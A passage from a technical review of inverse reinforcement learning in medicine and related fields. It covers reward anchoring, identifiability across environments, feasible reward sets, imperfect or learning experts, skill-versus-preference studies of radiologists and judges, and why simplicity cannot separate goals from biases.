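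Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That holds for fitting the old data, but the choice of anchor can change what the model predicts under new conditions. In the hourly example, suppose a better drug restores normal pressure with probability 0.9 instead of 0.7. Predicted use rises from 80% to 84% if the anchor is −3 for an hour of waiting, but falls to 73% if the anchor is zero.

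The fall is an artefact of the anchor. When the reward for waiting is set to zero, the fitted reward for giving the drug is +2.95 per hour, and it stops accruing when the patient recovers. A drug that works faster therefore earns less total reward, which makes the modelled clinicians less inclined to give it. The analyst could not detect this problem from the original records, because both anchors fit them perfectly.

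An anchor is safe to use under new conditions only if it is true of the decision-maker. A company may know what it pays for an engine, and that price can serve as an anchor. In a hospital, doing nothing is a poor anchor, though a tempting one, because leaving a patient with low blood pressure untreated for an hour has a negative reward, and its size is part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

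Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to move a reward to an environment with different transitions, discounting or temperature. They fix an anchor first, because without one there is no single reward to transfer. Estimating the reward from the old environment and then planning with it in the new one carries any error left over from fitting the old environment's value equation into the new plan. Their method instead solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that error but requires the old records to cover the situations that the new policy will lead to. Tests in a sepsis simulator supported this comparison of the two methods.

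Hao and colleagues prove, however, that the two procedures give the same answer with unlimited data. Solving the equations together reduces sampling error but can't correct a wrong anchor. With the anchor of zero, both procedures would predict that clinicians use the better drug less.

### Rewards that depend only on the patient's state

Another option is to assume that clinicians care about the patient's condition and not about the treatment itself. In the running example, this sets c to zero, leaving only the outcome weight of 3.47 and a prediction of 89% for the new drug. It also excludes side effects, price and the trouble of giving an injection as influences on the choice, unless the state includes their consequences.

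Even if clinicians do care only about the patient's state, that assumption may not be enough to determine their rewards. Suppose the drug sometimes raises the pressure too far, so that it leads to normal pressure in 70% of cases, low in 20% and high in 10%, while waiting leads to normal in 30% and low in 70%. If clinicians give the drug 80% of the time and we set the reward for low pressure to zero, then 0.4 times the reward for normal pressure plus 0.1 times the reward for high pressure must equal 1.39. This is one equation with two unknowns, so many pairs of rewards fit. One pair is 3.47 for normal and zero for high. Another is 4.47 for normal and −4 for high, which would mean that the clinicians consider overshooting much worse than leaving the pressure low.

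According to Kang, the actions must generally affect the next state in enough different ways that no potential that varies between states has the same expected next value after every action. If transitions are deterministic, and two states count as linked when different actions could lead to them from the same starting state, these links must connect all the states. For example, if surgical and medical patients never move between groups, an analyst can add a constant to the reward for every surgical state without affecting any decision. The analyst then can't tell from the records whether clinicians value an hour of stability more in one group than in the other.

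Adversarial IRL relies on a state-only reward of this kind. Kang shows that when its training works perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the discriminator's score is the logarithm of the expert's policy, which behaviour cloning already provides. Anything more we learn about the reward comes from the assumptions used to split the score into a reward and a potential.

### Watching the same goals in a different setting

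Data from a changed environment can narrow the possibilities if the goals stay the same. Suppose the hospital adopts the new drug and its clinicians use it in 93% of cases. The log odds rise, giving 0.6w − c ≈ 2.58. Subtracting the old equation, 0.4w − c = 1.39, gives 0.2w ≈ 1.19, so the weight w is about 6 and the cost c is about 1.

Cao and colleagues prove more generally that the expert's behaviour in two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, provided that the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second produces the same new reward, then the expert's behaviour in the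 two environments can't distinguish that reward from the original.

A change can be large and still fail this condition. Suppose a second hospital has healthier patients, who recover with probability 0.8 on the drug and 0.4 without it. The drug still raises the probability of recovery by 0.4. Clinicians whose reward lies anywhere on the line will give the drug in 80% of cases, so the second hospital's records don't help distinguish between those rewards.

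A small change may satisfy the condition but be of little practical use, because sampling error hides the difference between the rewards' predictions. Suppose the new drug works with probability 0.72. The outcome-only reward then predicts 81.1% use, and the reward with a drug cost of 1 predicts 81.8%. Even if we knew the old treatment rate exactly, we would need about 10,000 decisions for that gap to be twice its standard error. With a success rate of 0.9, we would need about 200. Cao and colleagues make the same point in terms of linear algebra. Unless the equations are well conditioned, small errors in the estimated policies will turn into large errors in the reward.

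A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. If the same reward function applies at every step and the analyst knows the value of each possible final state, changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can reveal the reward up to a constant. This also requires the actions to vary enough in how long they keep the patient in each state. Hospital stays rarely end at a fixed time, so this approach is more likely to help with planned courses of treatment.

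The different environments may also belong to different people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who share a reward but face different conditions, but in practice their rewards may differ. Suppose one anaesthetist uses the current drug, cares only about achieving normal blood pressure, with a weight of 3.47, and treats 80% of patients. A colleague has the new drug and gives normal pressure the same weight, but dislikes giving injections, with a penalty of 1, and so treats about 75%. An analyst who assumes that both have the same weight w and penalty c must solve 0.4w − c = 1.39 and 0.6w − c = 1.08. The solution is a weight of −1.53 on normal pressure and a bonus of 2 for giving the drug. The analyst would wrongly conclude that both anaesthetists want to keep blood pressure low, when they differ only modestly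 in how they feel about giving injections.

This is a serious obstacle in medicine, where clinicians vary as much as the 20 Belgian anaesthetists did. Following the same clinicians through a change in treatment is safer than comparing hospitals, although the clinicians' goals may change too, for instance if a new drug comes with new guidelines.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Without further data or assumptions, inference can identify only the feasible reward set, which is all the rewards compatible with the observed behaviour under the chosen behavioural model. In the running example, with the reward for waiting set to zero, this set is the line 0.4w − c = 1.39.

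Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing ways of using the set of rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour into three. Many algorithms return an arbitrary reward from the set, which works well only if it is close to the true reward. Cautious methods look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the value lost under the least favourable reward in the set. Others weight each reward and minimise the average regret.

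The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, so its average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. An analyst can therefore calculate the centroid, or centre, of the set and plan with that one reward function.

The weights are difficult to choose. Lazzati and Metelli show that the natural choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others even without any data. They construct a different weighting that treats all policies equally, and derive the exact centroid. For the maximum causal entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of the policy.

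So weighting the rewards equally leads back to the reward that explains nothing. Analysts can still estimate it from the records without knowing how patients respond to treatment, and the best policy under it is also the best under the true reward, as long as the environment doesn't change. In a new environment, it still rewards whatever the expert used to do. Lazzati and Metelli tested their centroids on a grid where the arrow keys now moved the agent in the opposite direction, and found that the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's old key presses.

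A little medical knowledge can reverse the recommendation. Suppose clinicians agree that the penalty for giving the drug lies between 0 and 2, and the hospital has to switch to the weaker drug, which restores normal pressure with probability 0.4. Averaging over that range gives a penalty of 1 and a weight of 5.97, which makes the weaker drug worse than waiting by 0.40, whereas the log-policy reward makes it better by 1.39. The cautious method also favours waiting, since giving the weaker drug could lose up to 1.15 and waiting could lose at most 0.35. The centroid is a reasonable default when an analyst knows nothing about the subject, but hospitals usually have some relevant knowledge.

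### Predictions that survive

An analyst can also keep the whole set and calculate each prediction under every reward in it. If the results agree, the analyst can make the prediction without knowing the true reward. The table gives the results for several changes to the running example. The last column shows the log-policy reward, which we can exclude if we are sure that clinicians don't enjoy giving the drug for its own sake.

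| Change | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Log-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery 0.1 more likely with or without the drug | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Extra penalty of 0.5 for each use of the drug | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Drug works with probability 0.69 | 79% | 79% | 79% | 80% |
| Drug works with probability 0.9 | 89% | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| Drug works with probability 0.4 | 59% | 40% | 24% | 80% |

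Adding the same known penalty to every reward in the set does not change the differences between them. The rewards still differ only by potential shaping, so they still imply the same policy as each other. This also holds for long sequences of decisions, provided that patients respond as before and the discount factor is unchanged. It holds too when a treatment is no longer available, as when the pharmacy ran out of drug A.

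But the amount has to be in the same units as the reward. To predict the effect of charging wards €50 per dose, an analyst must know how much clinicians care about €50, and can't learn that from the records if the price has never varied. The Danish car tax described by Rawat and Rust raised the same difficulty.

Changes in how patients respond are riskier. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward inferred under the standard models is guaranteed to carry over to different transition probabilities, however small the change. In the worst case, the inferred reward ranks policies in the opposite order from the true one. The predictions in the fourth row of the table stay within about a percentage point of each other, but the feasible set also contains a reward with a drug cost of 100 and a weight of 253 on normal pressure. These two terms almost cancel at the drug's current success rate of 0.70.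 At 0.69 they no longer do, and predicted use drops to 24%. The theorem applies to unlimited sets of rewards, so an analyst who can defend even a rough limit on the drug's cost still gets useful predictions for small changes.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for the discount factor. In the hourly example, reducing the factor from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers predicted use of the drug from 80% to 65% if the anchor for waiting is −3, but raises it to 90% if the anchor is zero. If a hospital wants its adviser to give more weight to long-term results than its clinicians do, it can't assume the inferred reward will still be suitable.

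For larger changes in treatment, the set may still determine the direction. As long as the penalty for giving the drug isn't negative, at least 89% of patients will get the drug that works with probability 0.9, so the hospital knows that it should stock more. The range for the weaker drug, from 24% to 59%, is too wide to plan with, and the set doesn't determine whether an adviser should recommend it. The weaker drug adds 0.1 to the chance of normal pressure, so it is worth giving if its penalty is less than a tenth of the weight on normal pressure. On the line of rewards that fit, this means a penalty below 0.46. To find out whether the drug is worth giving, the hospital can ask the clinicians if they would accept its side effects to raise the chance of normal pressure by ten percentage points.

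## Separating noise, skill and goals

So far, the running example has treated the clinicians as a single decision-maker who gives the drug in 80% of cases. The same rate could come from a group in which four out of five clinicians always give the drug and the fifth never does. The two cases look the same in pooled records, but they can be told apart if the records show who made each decision. A clinician who gives the drug 80% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of giving it ten times in a row, and about a one in ten million chance of withholding it ten times in a row. In the split group, every clinician does one or the other. Ten decisions from each of five clinicians are therefore enough to tell the cases apart.

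The difference affects predictions. Suppose the hospital gets the drug that works with probability 0.9. A softmax model fitted to the pooled records, with no penalty for giving the drug, predicts that use will rise to 89%. In the split group, the four clinicians who always treat will keep doing so, and the fifth will switch only if that clinician's penalty is below 0.6, on a scale where normal pressure is worth 1. Use will therefore either stay at 80% or rise to 100%.

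Real clinicians fall between these extremes. The treatment rates of the eight busiest Belgian anaesthetists differed by up to 40 percentage points. A rate based on 150 episodes has a standard error of about four points, so chance can't explain that gap. But none of the eight always or never treated, so each also varied from case to case.

Identifiers show that clinicians differ but not why. A clinician who rarely treats may dislike the drug's side effects or overestimate how often pressure recovers without it. Or the clinician may see healthier patients or know something that isn't in the chart.

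### Noise or weak preferences

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on values divided by the temperature, so people are hard to compare. Suppose clinician A gives the drug in 80% of cases and clinician B in 95%, and neither sees any downside to giving it. Their log odds of giving it are 1.39 and 2.94. B may care 2.1 times as much about normal pressure as A does, or the two may care equally and B may choose with less than half the noise. More records of this decision won't show which explanation is right.

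Records of other decisions help a little. A lower temperature multiplies the log odds of all B's choices by the same factor, while a stronger preference for normal pressure changes only the log odds of choices that affect pressure. If B is no more consistent than A when choosing between two antibiotics, a general difference in noise is an unlikely explanation. But we still can't distinguish caring more about everything from choosing with less noise.

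The analyst needs a further assumption to separate temperature from how strongly a clinician cares. The analyst can infer A and B's relative temperatures from their records by assuming they have the same reward, or compare how strongly they care by assuming they have the same temperature. A known price can also fix the reward scale, but comparing the two clinicians then requires assuming that a euro matters equally to both.

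The overall scale of the rewards doesn't affect advice to one clinician, but it matters when a hospital ranks clinicians by skill or combines their goals. If an analyst fits clinicians A and B at the same temperature and B's rewards come out about twice as large, averaging them gives B about twice as much weight as A, perhaps only because B is more consistent.

### Discarding unusual decisions

One response to imperfect experts is to remove the records that look worst and fit the reward again. Bovenzi and colleagues tried this on their patients with low blood pressure and on 6,224 with sepsis. They fitted a reward to all the stays by maximum entropy IRL, and used it to compare each recorded action with the best available one. Each stay then received a score:

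C = exp( average over the stay of [r_chosen − r_best] )

Here r_chosen is the expected reward of the next state after the clinician's action, and r_best is the expected reward after the best action. If one of a stay's ten decisions falls short by 0.4 and the rest match the best action, the stay scores exp(−0.04), or 0.96. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring half of the stays and fitted a second reward to the rest. Because the score counts only the next state's reward, it can penalise a clinician who accepts a worse next state for a later benefit.

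Like a policy of always choosing the most common treatment, the method relies on the majority being right. Suppose 100 patients have one recorded decision each, and 80 get the drug. The first fitted reward is higher for the drug than for waiting, so discarding the worst half removes all 20 patients whose clinicians waited and 30 who got the drug. All 50 remaining patients got the drug, so the second fit can keep increasing the weight on normal pressure without ever reaching a best value. If the drug was the wrong choice, pruning has removed every correct decision and raised the probability that the model assigns to the wrong one.

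Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus, and that an inaccurate first model could lead them to discard the wrong stays. They suggest repeating the first fit from different starting points and removing only stays that consistently score badly. That would protect against an unstable fit, but it wouldn't help if the consensus itself were mistaken.

Their main evidence of improvement is that the new policies earn more reward, particularly for low blood pressure, but they measured this with a reward learned from the same records. Stays with low scores also tended to end in worse states, again as judged by a learned reward. They detected no association between the discarded stays and death in hospital (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). They point out that death is only one outcome and suggest looking at recovery of vital signs or length of stay.

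The second reward also agrees only partly with medical knowledge. After pruning for low blood pressure, average lactate in the 25 worst-scoring states rose from 4.5 to 5.3, which suggests sicker patients, as expected. But mean arterial pressure averaged 76 mmHg in these states, compared with 69 in the 25 best-scoring states. Pressure varied widely among the worst states, and some may have been bad for other reasons, but their higher average is still odd for a reward meant to describe the treatment of low blood pressure.

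The study reports that Black patients would gain 0.0098 more than White patients from the consensus treatment, on a reward scale from −1 to 1. The paper's introduction attributes this result to sepsis, but its results section attributes it to low blood pressure. Without an independent measure of outcomes, the finding is a reason to investigate unequal care, but it is not evidence of how much better the consensus treatment would be.

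### Combining imperfect experts

Another approach keeps every expert but limits how far each can be from optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the analyst to state ε, the most value each expert could be losing. For each expert, the method finds the set of rewards under which the loss is at most ε. The true reward should be in the intersection of these sets.

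In the running example, let normal pressure be worth 1 and the penalty for the drug be c. Clinician A gives the drug to 80% of patients and clinician C to 30%, and the analyst assumes that neither loses more than 0.05 per patient. If c is below 0.4, the drug is the better choice, so A loses 0.2 × (0.4 − c) by sometimes waiting. If c is above 0.4, A loses 0.8 × (c − 0.4) by sometimes treating. A's records therefore limit c to between 0.15 and 0.46. The same calculation for C gives a range from 0.33 to 0.57, so the two sets of records together limit c to between 0.33 and 0.46.

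Kim and colleagues prove that adding an expert never enlarges the set of candidate rewards, and they work out exactly when the set shrinks. They also show that the set can come close to the one an optimal expert would give, even if no expert is nearly optimal, because different experts can rule out different wrong rewards. A likelihood-based method may miss this because it tends to give high rewards to whatever occurs most often. The paper constructs cases where maximum entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the experts both stay wrong by a fixed amount, while intersecting the experts' reward sets gives the right answer.

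All of this depends on the declared limits. If the true penalty is 0.2, A loses 0.04 per patient, which is within its limit, but C loses 0.14, which exceeds its limit, so the intersection excludes the true penalty. Generous limits avoid this error but leave a wide range of possible penalties, and the guarantee that doesn't need a nearly optimal expert requires some limits to be almost exact. A hospital might be able to rank its clinicians by peer review, but it would struggle to say how much value each one loses under an unknown reward.

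The intersection also always includes rewards that make every action equally good. In the example, a penalty of exactly 0.4 makes treating and waiting equally good, so clinicians lose no reward whichever they choose. Kim and colleagues therefore add ways to choose an informative reward from the set. They tested the approach on grid worlds and on training language models, not on medical decisions.

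Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to estimate each expert's skill instead of asking the analyst to declare it. They model the records of expert i as a mixture:

ρ_i(s,a) = e_i ρ_good(s,a) + (1 − e_i) ρ_bad(s,a)

Here ρ_i(s,a) is how often state s and action a appear together in expert i's records, and e_i is the share of those records that comes from good practice. All the experts' records mix the same good and bad practice in different proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict whose records a state and action came from, and converts its predictions into a probability that the action was good. It then re-estimates each expert's skill from these probabilities and repeats.

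If clinicians A and C have equal numbers of records, a patient who got the drug has a 73% chance of being A's, and one who didn't has a 22% chance. So the classifier can learn that treating is typical of A, but not whether treating is good practice. The skill levels of A and C are 0.8 and 0.3 if good practice means treating, or 0.2 and 0.7 if it means waiting, and both possibilities fit the records equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert to label one or a few examples.

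In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed others even when only 5 to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from good practice. In a hospital, however, differences in goals would look like differences in skill, because the method assumes that demonstrators share the same good and bad practice. An anaesthetist who gives the drug less often out of concern about side effects would appear less expert. The method also refines its scores by letting the learner act, which a hospital could allow only in a simulator.

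### Experts who are still learning

Some experts improve during the recorded period. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who starts out choosing badly. The answer depends on how the person learns.

The first case is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per decision, relative to the best fixed policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's most recent action in a given situation is the best one. When there is a single repeated decision, an observer who follows this rule has a total loss at most one unit greater than the learner's.

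The observer can't work out how much better the best action is, though. After trying both options, a trainee may settle on the drug whether its advantage is 0.1 or 0.3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of estimating reward sizes, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

A learner may also make softmax choices using estimates that gradually approach the true values. This learner never stops making mistakes, and the frequency of the mistakes depends on the size of the rewards. An observer who knows the softmax temperature and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance can therefore estimate the rewards from the share of decisions in which the learner chose each action.

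For example, suppose a trainee gives the drug half the time in the first 100 decisions and 80% of the time afterwards. After 200 decisions, the overall rate is 65% and the log odds are 0.62, less than half the 1.39 that corresponds to the later 80% rate. After 1,000 decisions, the rate is 77% and the log odds are 1.21. A longer record reduces the effect of the early mistakes, but pooling short records from many trainees wouldn't.

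### Fixing the goal and inferring the limits

IRL usually assumes how well people choose and infers what they want. With Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling, the analyst can instead specify a reward, such as one that penalises tests and wrong diagnoses, and estimate how the clinician falls short of pursuing it perfectly.

Their model describes the clinician by a belief b about the patient's condition. The clinician chooses according to

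π(a|b) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(b,a)/τ)

where π₀ is a baseline, such as clinical guidelines. A clinician with a high temperature sticks to the baseline even when another action has a higher value, while a more flexible clinician departs from it. A second parameter measures optimism by allowing the clinician's picture of how diseases and tests behave to lean towards favourable possibilities. A third measures how readily the clinician's beliefs adapt to surprising evidence. All three represent limits on how much information a person can process.

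Jarrett and colleagues simulated a doctor who can keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Half the patients are ill and the test is 70% accurate. After one, two and three positive results in a row, the true probability of illness is 70%, 84% and 93%. A neutral doctor diagnoses illness after three positive results. Two other simulated doctors, one optimistic and one whose beliefs adapt poorly, both tend to stop after two.

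These doctors stop early for different reasons. The optimistic doctor overreacts to the evidence, as if the test were more accurate than it is. The other doctor reads the evidence correctly but needs less of it to reach a diagnosis. Better information about the test might help the optimistic doctor but not the other.

Ordinary IRL couldn't tell the two simulated doctors' biases apart. The researchers had set the penalty for a wrong diagnosis at 3.6 times the benefit of a correct one. IRL estimated this ratio as 2.70 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 for the other, with uncertainties of about 0.3, so both appeared less averse to mistakes than they were. Inverse decision modelling distinguished the two biases, but the researchers had generated the behaviour from the same kind of model that they then fitted, and they supplied the correct reward.

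Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to 1,737 patients in ADNI, the dementia database. The clinician decided whether to order an MRI scan, with a reward of −1 for ordering it and 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain of a diagnosis. A larger optimism parameter means closer to neutral. It was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians were much less optimistic about these groups, which they say agrees with medical knowledge about risk.

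The analysis used the same reward for every patient, so if clinicians value a firm diagnosis differently in older patients, that preference may appear in the model as a difference in optimism. Jarrett and colleagues call their results an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour, not a claim about how clinicians actually think. As with INTERPOLE, the results could help a hospital choose cases for review but don't prove poor care.

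### Separating skill from preference

Economists have made more progress where records show which decisions were wrong and where similar cases go to different experts. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 3,199 radiologists who looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays at emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Their main sample contained 4,663,840 cases from 104 local units. They counted a case as missed if the patient received no pneumonia diagnosis at first but received one within the next ten days.

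Suppose that, out of 1,000 similar patients, 50 have pneumonia. One radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in 80 patients and misses five cases. Another diagnoses it in 120 and misses 15. If the second radiologist were equally skilled but more cautious, the 120 would include all 80 that the first radiologist diagnosed, so the second would miss at most five. The extra misses must come from less accurate readings.

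Chan and colleagues found this pattern in the real records. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if skill were uniform. The diagnosis rate was 8.9% for a radiologist at the 10th percentile and 12.3% for one at the 90th. When radiologists were ranked separately by miss rate, the rate rose from 0.2% to 1.8% between the same percentiles.

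The comparison requires radiologists to see similar patients. X-rays usually go to whoever is on call, so the researchers assumed that assignment was as good as random among patients who came to the same place at similar times. They checked this with 77 patient and order characteristics, which strongly predicted whether a patient had a pneumonia diagnosis but did little to predict which radiologist read the X-ray. The full sample had small imbalances. In 44 units where patients' ages didn't differ significantly between radiologists, the positive relationship between diagnoses and misses was even stronger.

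Chan and colleagues added a model to measure skill and preferences separately. In the model, each X-ray gives the radiologist a signal of the patient's condition, and skill is the correlation between the signal and the actual condition. The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia if the signal is above a threshold, which depends on skill and on how much worse the radiologist considers a miss than a false alarm. The model assumes that signals and conditions follow a joint normal distribution.

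The average correlation was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, which means diagnosing pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 6.71), or 13%. Less skilled radiologists diagnose more patients because their signals are less accurate, so they can less often be sure that the probability is below this low threshold. Preferences varied less, with the ratio ranging from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th, which correspond to thresholds of 15% and 11%.

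| Change in the model | Reduction in variation in diagnosis rates | Reduction in variation in miss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Give all radiologists the same skill | 39% | 78% |
| Give all radiologists the same preferences | 29% | No significant effect |

An analyst who assumed that radiologists were equally skilled would attribute all the variation to preferences and might recommend a common threshold. According to the model, that would make outcomes worse overall, because less skilled radiologists would miss more cases. Combining the readings of two radiologists would close 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis, if their errors were independent.

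The evidence that skill varies is stronger than these exact figures because it doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution. The model's measure of skill also includes effort and how clearly the radiologist communicates with other doctors. Differences attributed to preference could instead come from a radiologist's mistaken belief about their own accuracy, which would shift the threshold in the same way.

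### Testing for mistakes

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any stable preferences, combined with accurate beliefs and any private information, could explain a person's decisions. If not, the person is making systematic prediction mistakes. This question is narrower, and answering it requires fewer assumptions about how people process information.

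His main example is New York City judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The records show whether released defendants failed to appear in court, but not what detained ones would have done. The analyst must specify which characteristics may affect a judge's preferences directly. For instance, a defendant's race may affect those preferences directly, while a history of missed court dates may matter only because it helps predict whether the defendant will miss another.

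Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, those with such a history fail to appear 40% of the time when this judge releases them. Among those without it whom the judge detains, at most 25% would have failed to appear. Releasing the first group makes sense only if the judge tolerates a risk of at least 40%, and detaining the second makes sense only if the judge tolerates no more than 25%. No preference can satisfy both conditions. For a broad class of preferences, Rambachan proves that decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs exactly when

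highest failure rate in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit in any detained group

for defendants whose preference-related characteristics are the same.

The upper limits come from comparing judges who receive similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 out of 100 and 9 fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 and 18 fail to appear. The 10 defendants the lenient judge detained could add at most 10 failures, so each group of 100 contains between 18 and 28 people who would fail to appear if released. The strict judge's 40 detainees must include between 9 and 19 of them, or 22.5% to 47.5%. As with the radiologists, this works because cases are assigned almost at random.

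Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. These judges distinguished too little between defendants with predictably low risk and those with predictably high risk. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where these mistakes occurred did at least as well as the judges. Replacing the judges entirely could make results worse, depending on how society weighs detention against missed court dates.

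Passing the test doesn't show that a judge predicts well. Almost any pattern of decisions passes if the analyst allows every characteristic to affect preferences, or assumes nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved. A judge may also fail because the analyst was wrong about which characteristics don't affect preferences. Rambachan suggests applying the same approach to doctors who decide which patients to test for a heart attack. A doctor might test younger patients at lower risk because they have more years of life to lose. If the analyst assumes that age affects only the doctor's predictions, the analyst could mistake this preference for a prediction error.

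## When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

A judge who is wrong about a defendant's risk, or a radiologist who overestimates their own accuracy, acts on beliefs that the analyst can't see. An analyst who assumes the wrong beliefs will usually infer the wrong goals. Suppose the clinicians in the running example think the drug restores normal pressure with probability 0.5, but the true figure is 0.7. They know that waiting works with probability 0.3. The drug has no cost, and the temperature is 1. If they give the drug in 80% of cases, then 0.2 times their weight on normal pressure equals 1.39, so the weight is 6.93. An analyst who assumes the clinicians know the drug's true success rate divides 1.39 by 0.4 instead and gets 3.47.

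The analyst's model reproduces the 80% exactly, so the mistake shows only when something changes. If a lecture teaches the clinicians the true success rate, they will start giving the drug in 94% of cases, while the analyst's model predicts no change. Or suppose a new treatment raises the chance of normal pressure by 0.5 but has side effects that the clinicians score at −2. By their own weight, the raised chance is worth 3.47, so the treatment is worth 1.47 more than waiting. The inferred weight is only 3.47, so an adviser using it would value the raised chance at 1.73 and reject the treatment.

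A larger false belief can reverse the inferred goal. Clinicians with the same weight of 6.93 who think the drug works with probability 0.2 give it to only a third of patients. The analyst then gets a weight of −1.73 and concludes that the clinicians want blood pressure to stay low.

Some misspecification is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. There is also a basic obstacle to learning the right behavioural model from the records along with the goals.

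### Any goal fits some way of deciding

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume a hypothetical analyst with full knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation.

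Even this analyst learns nothing about the reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Under this planner, the clinicians could want normal pressure, low pressure or nothing at all, and they would still give the drug in 80% of cases.

Watching the same clinicians use a different drug helped earlier because the analyst knew how their goals led to their choices. Without that knowledge, any goal could explain a change in behaviour, since the planner could produce any response to the new drug.

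Nor can an adviser make itself safe by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which states that for any policy π the adviser follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

In other words, for some reward function, the adviser's regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose each action in the running example has an unknown reward between −1 and 1. The worst mistake is to choose an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which loses 2. An adviser that always gives the drug could lose 2. One that tosses a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

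The problem also arises with people. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a hypothetical long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations. But he may be in denial about the health risks, or convinced that he would relapse, and an assistant that kept offering him cigarettes would not be helping him.

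### Simplicity does not settle the question

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then examine three pairs that fit any policy but are plainly wrong as descriptions of a person.

| Planner | Reward | What an adviser would do if it accepted the pair |
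|---|---|---|
| Follow the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Treat all options as equally good |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy current practice |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person does |

All three pairs in the table are nearly as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits needs only a short addition to become a program for the policy. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is close to this minimum.

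A similar argument applies if we reverse the sign of the person's real reward and have their real planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't distinguish clinicians who competently pursue normal pressure from clinicians who want low pressure and reliably choose the worst actions for achieving it.

These proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language that represents the true explanation with a single symbol, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem, and they argue that requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex doesn't either, because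 one could use different pairs from the table in different situations.

They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the ones in the table, and their arguments for this are qualitative. A full account of human planning has to state the size of every bias. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational, and their judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. So the true explanation seems to need information that even a complete description of behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, many people have looked for a simple rule that separates goals from errors, and nobody has found one.

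If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. The argument holds even if the conjecture is false, because the true explanation is then about as simple as its own mirror image and the ones in the table, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need normative assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a sensible decision. Observation alone can't supply these. Softmax choice, for example, assumes that people take better actions more often. A weaker assumption is that clinicians prefer normal pressure to dangerously low pressure, which excludes the mirror image without assuming that they choose well. People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions.

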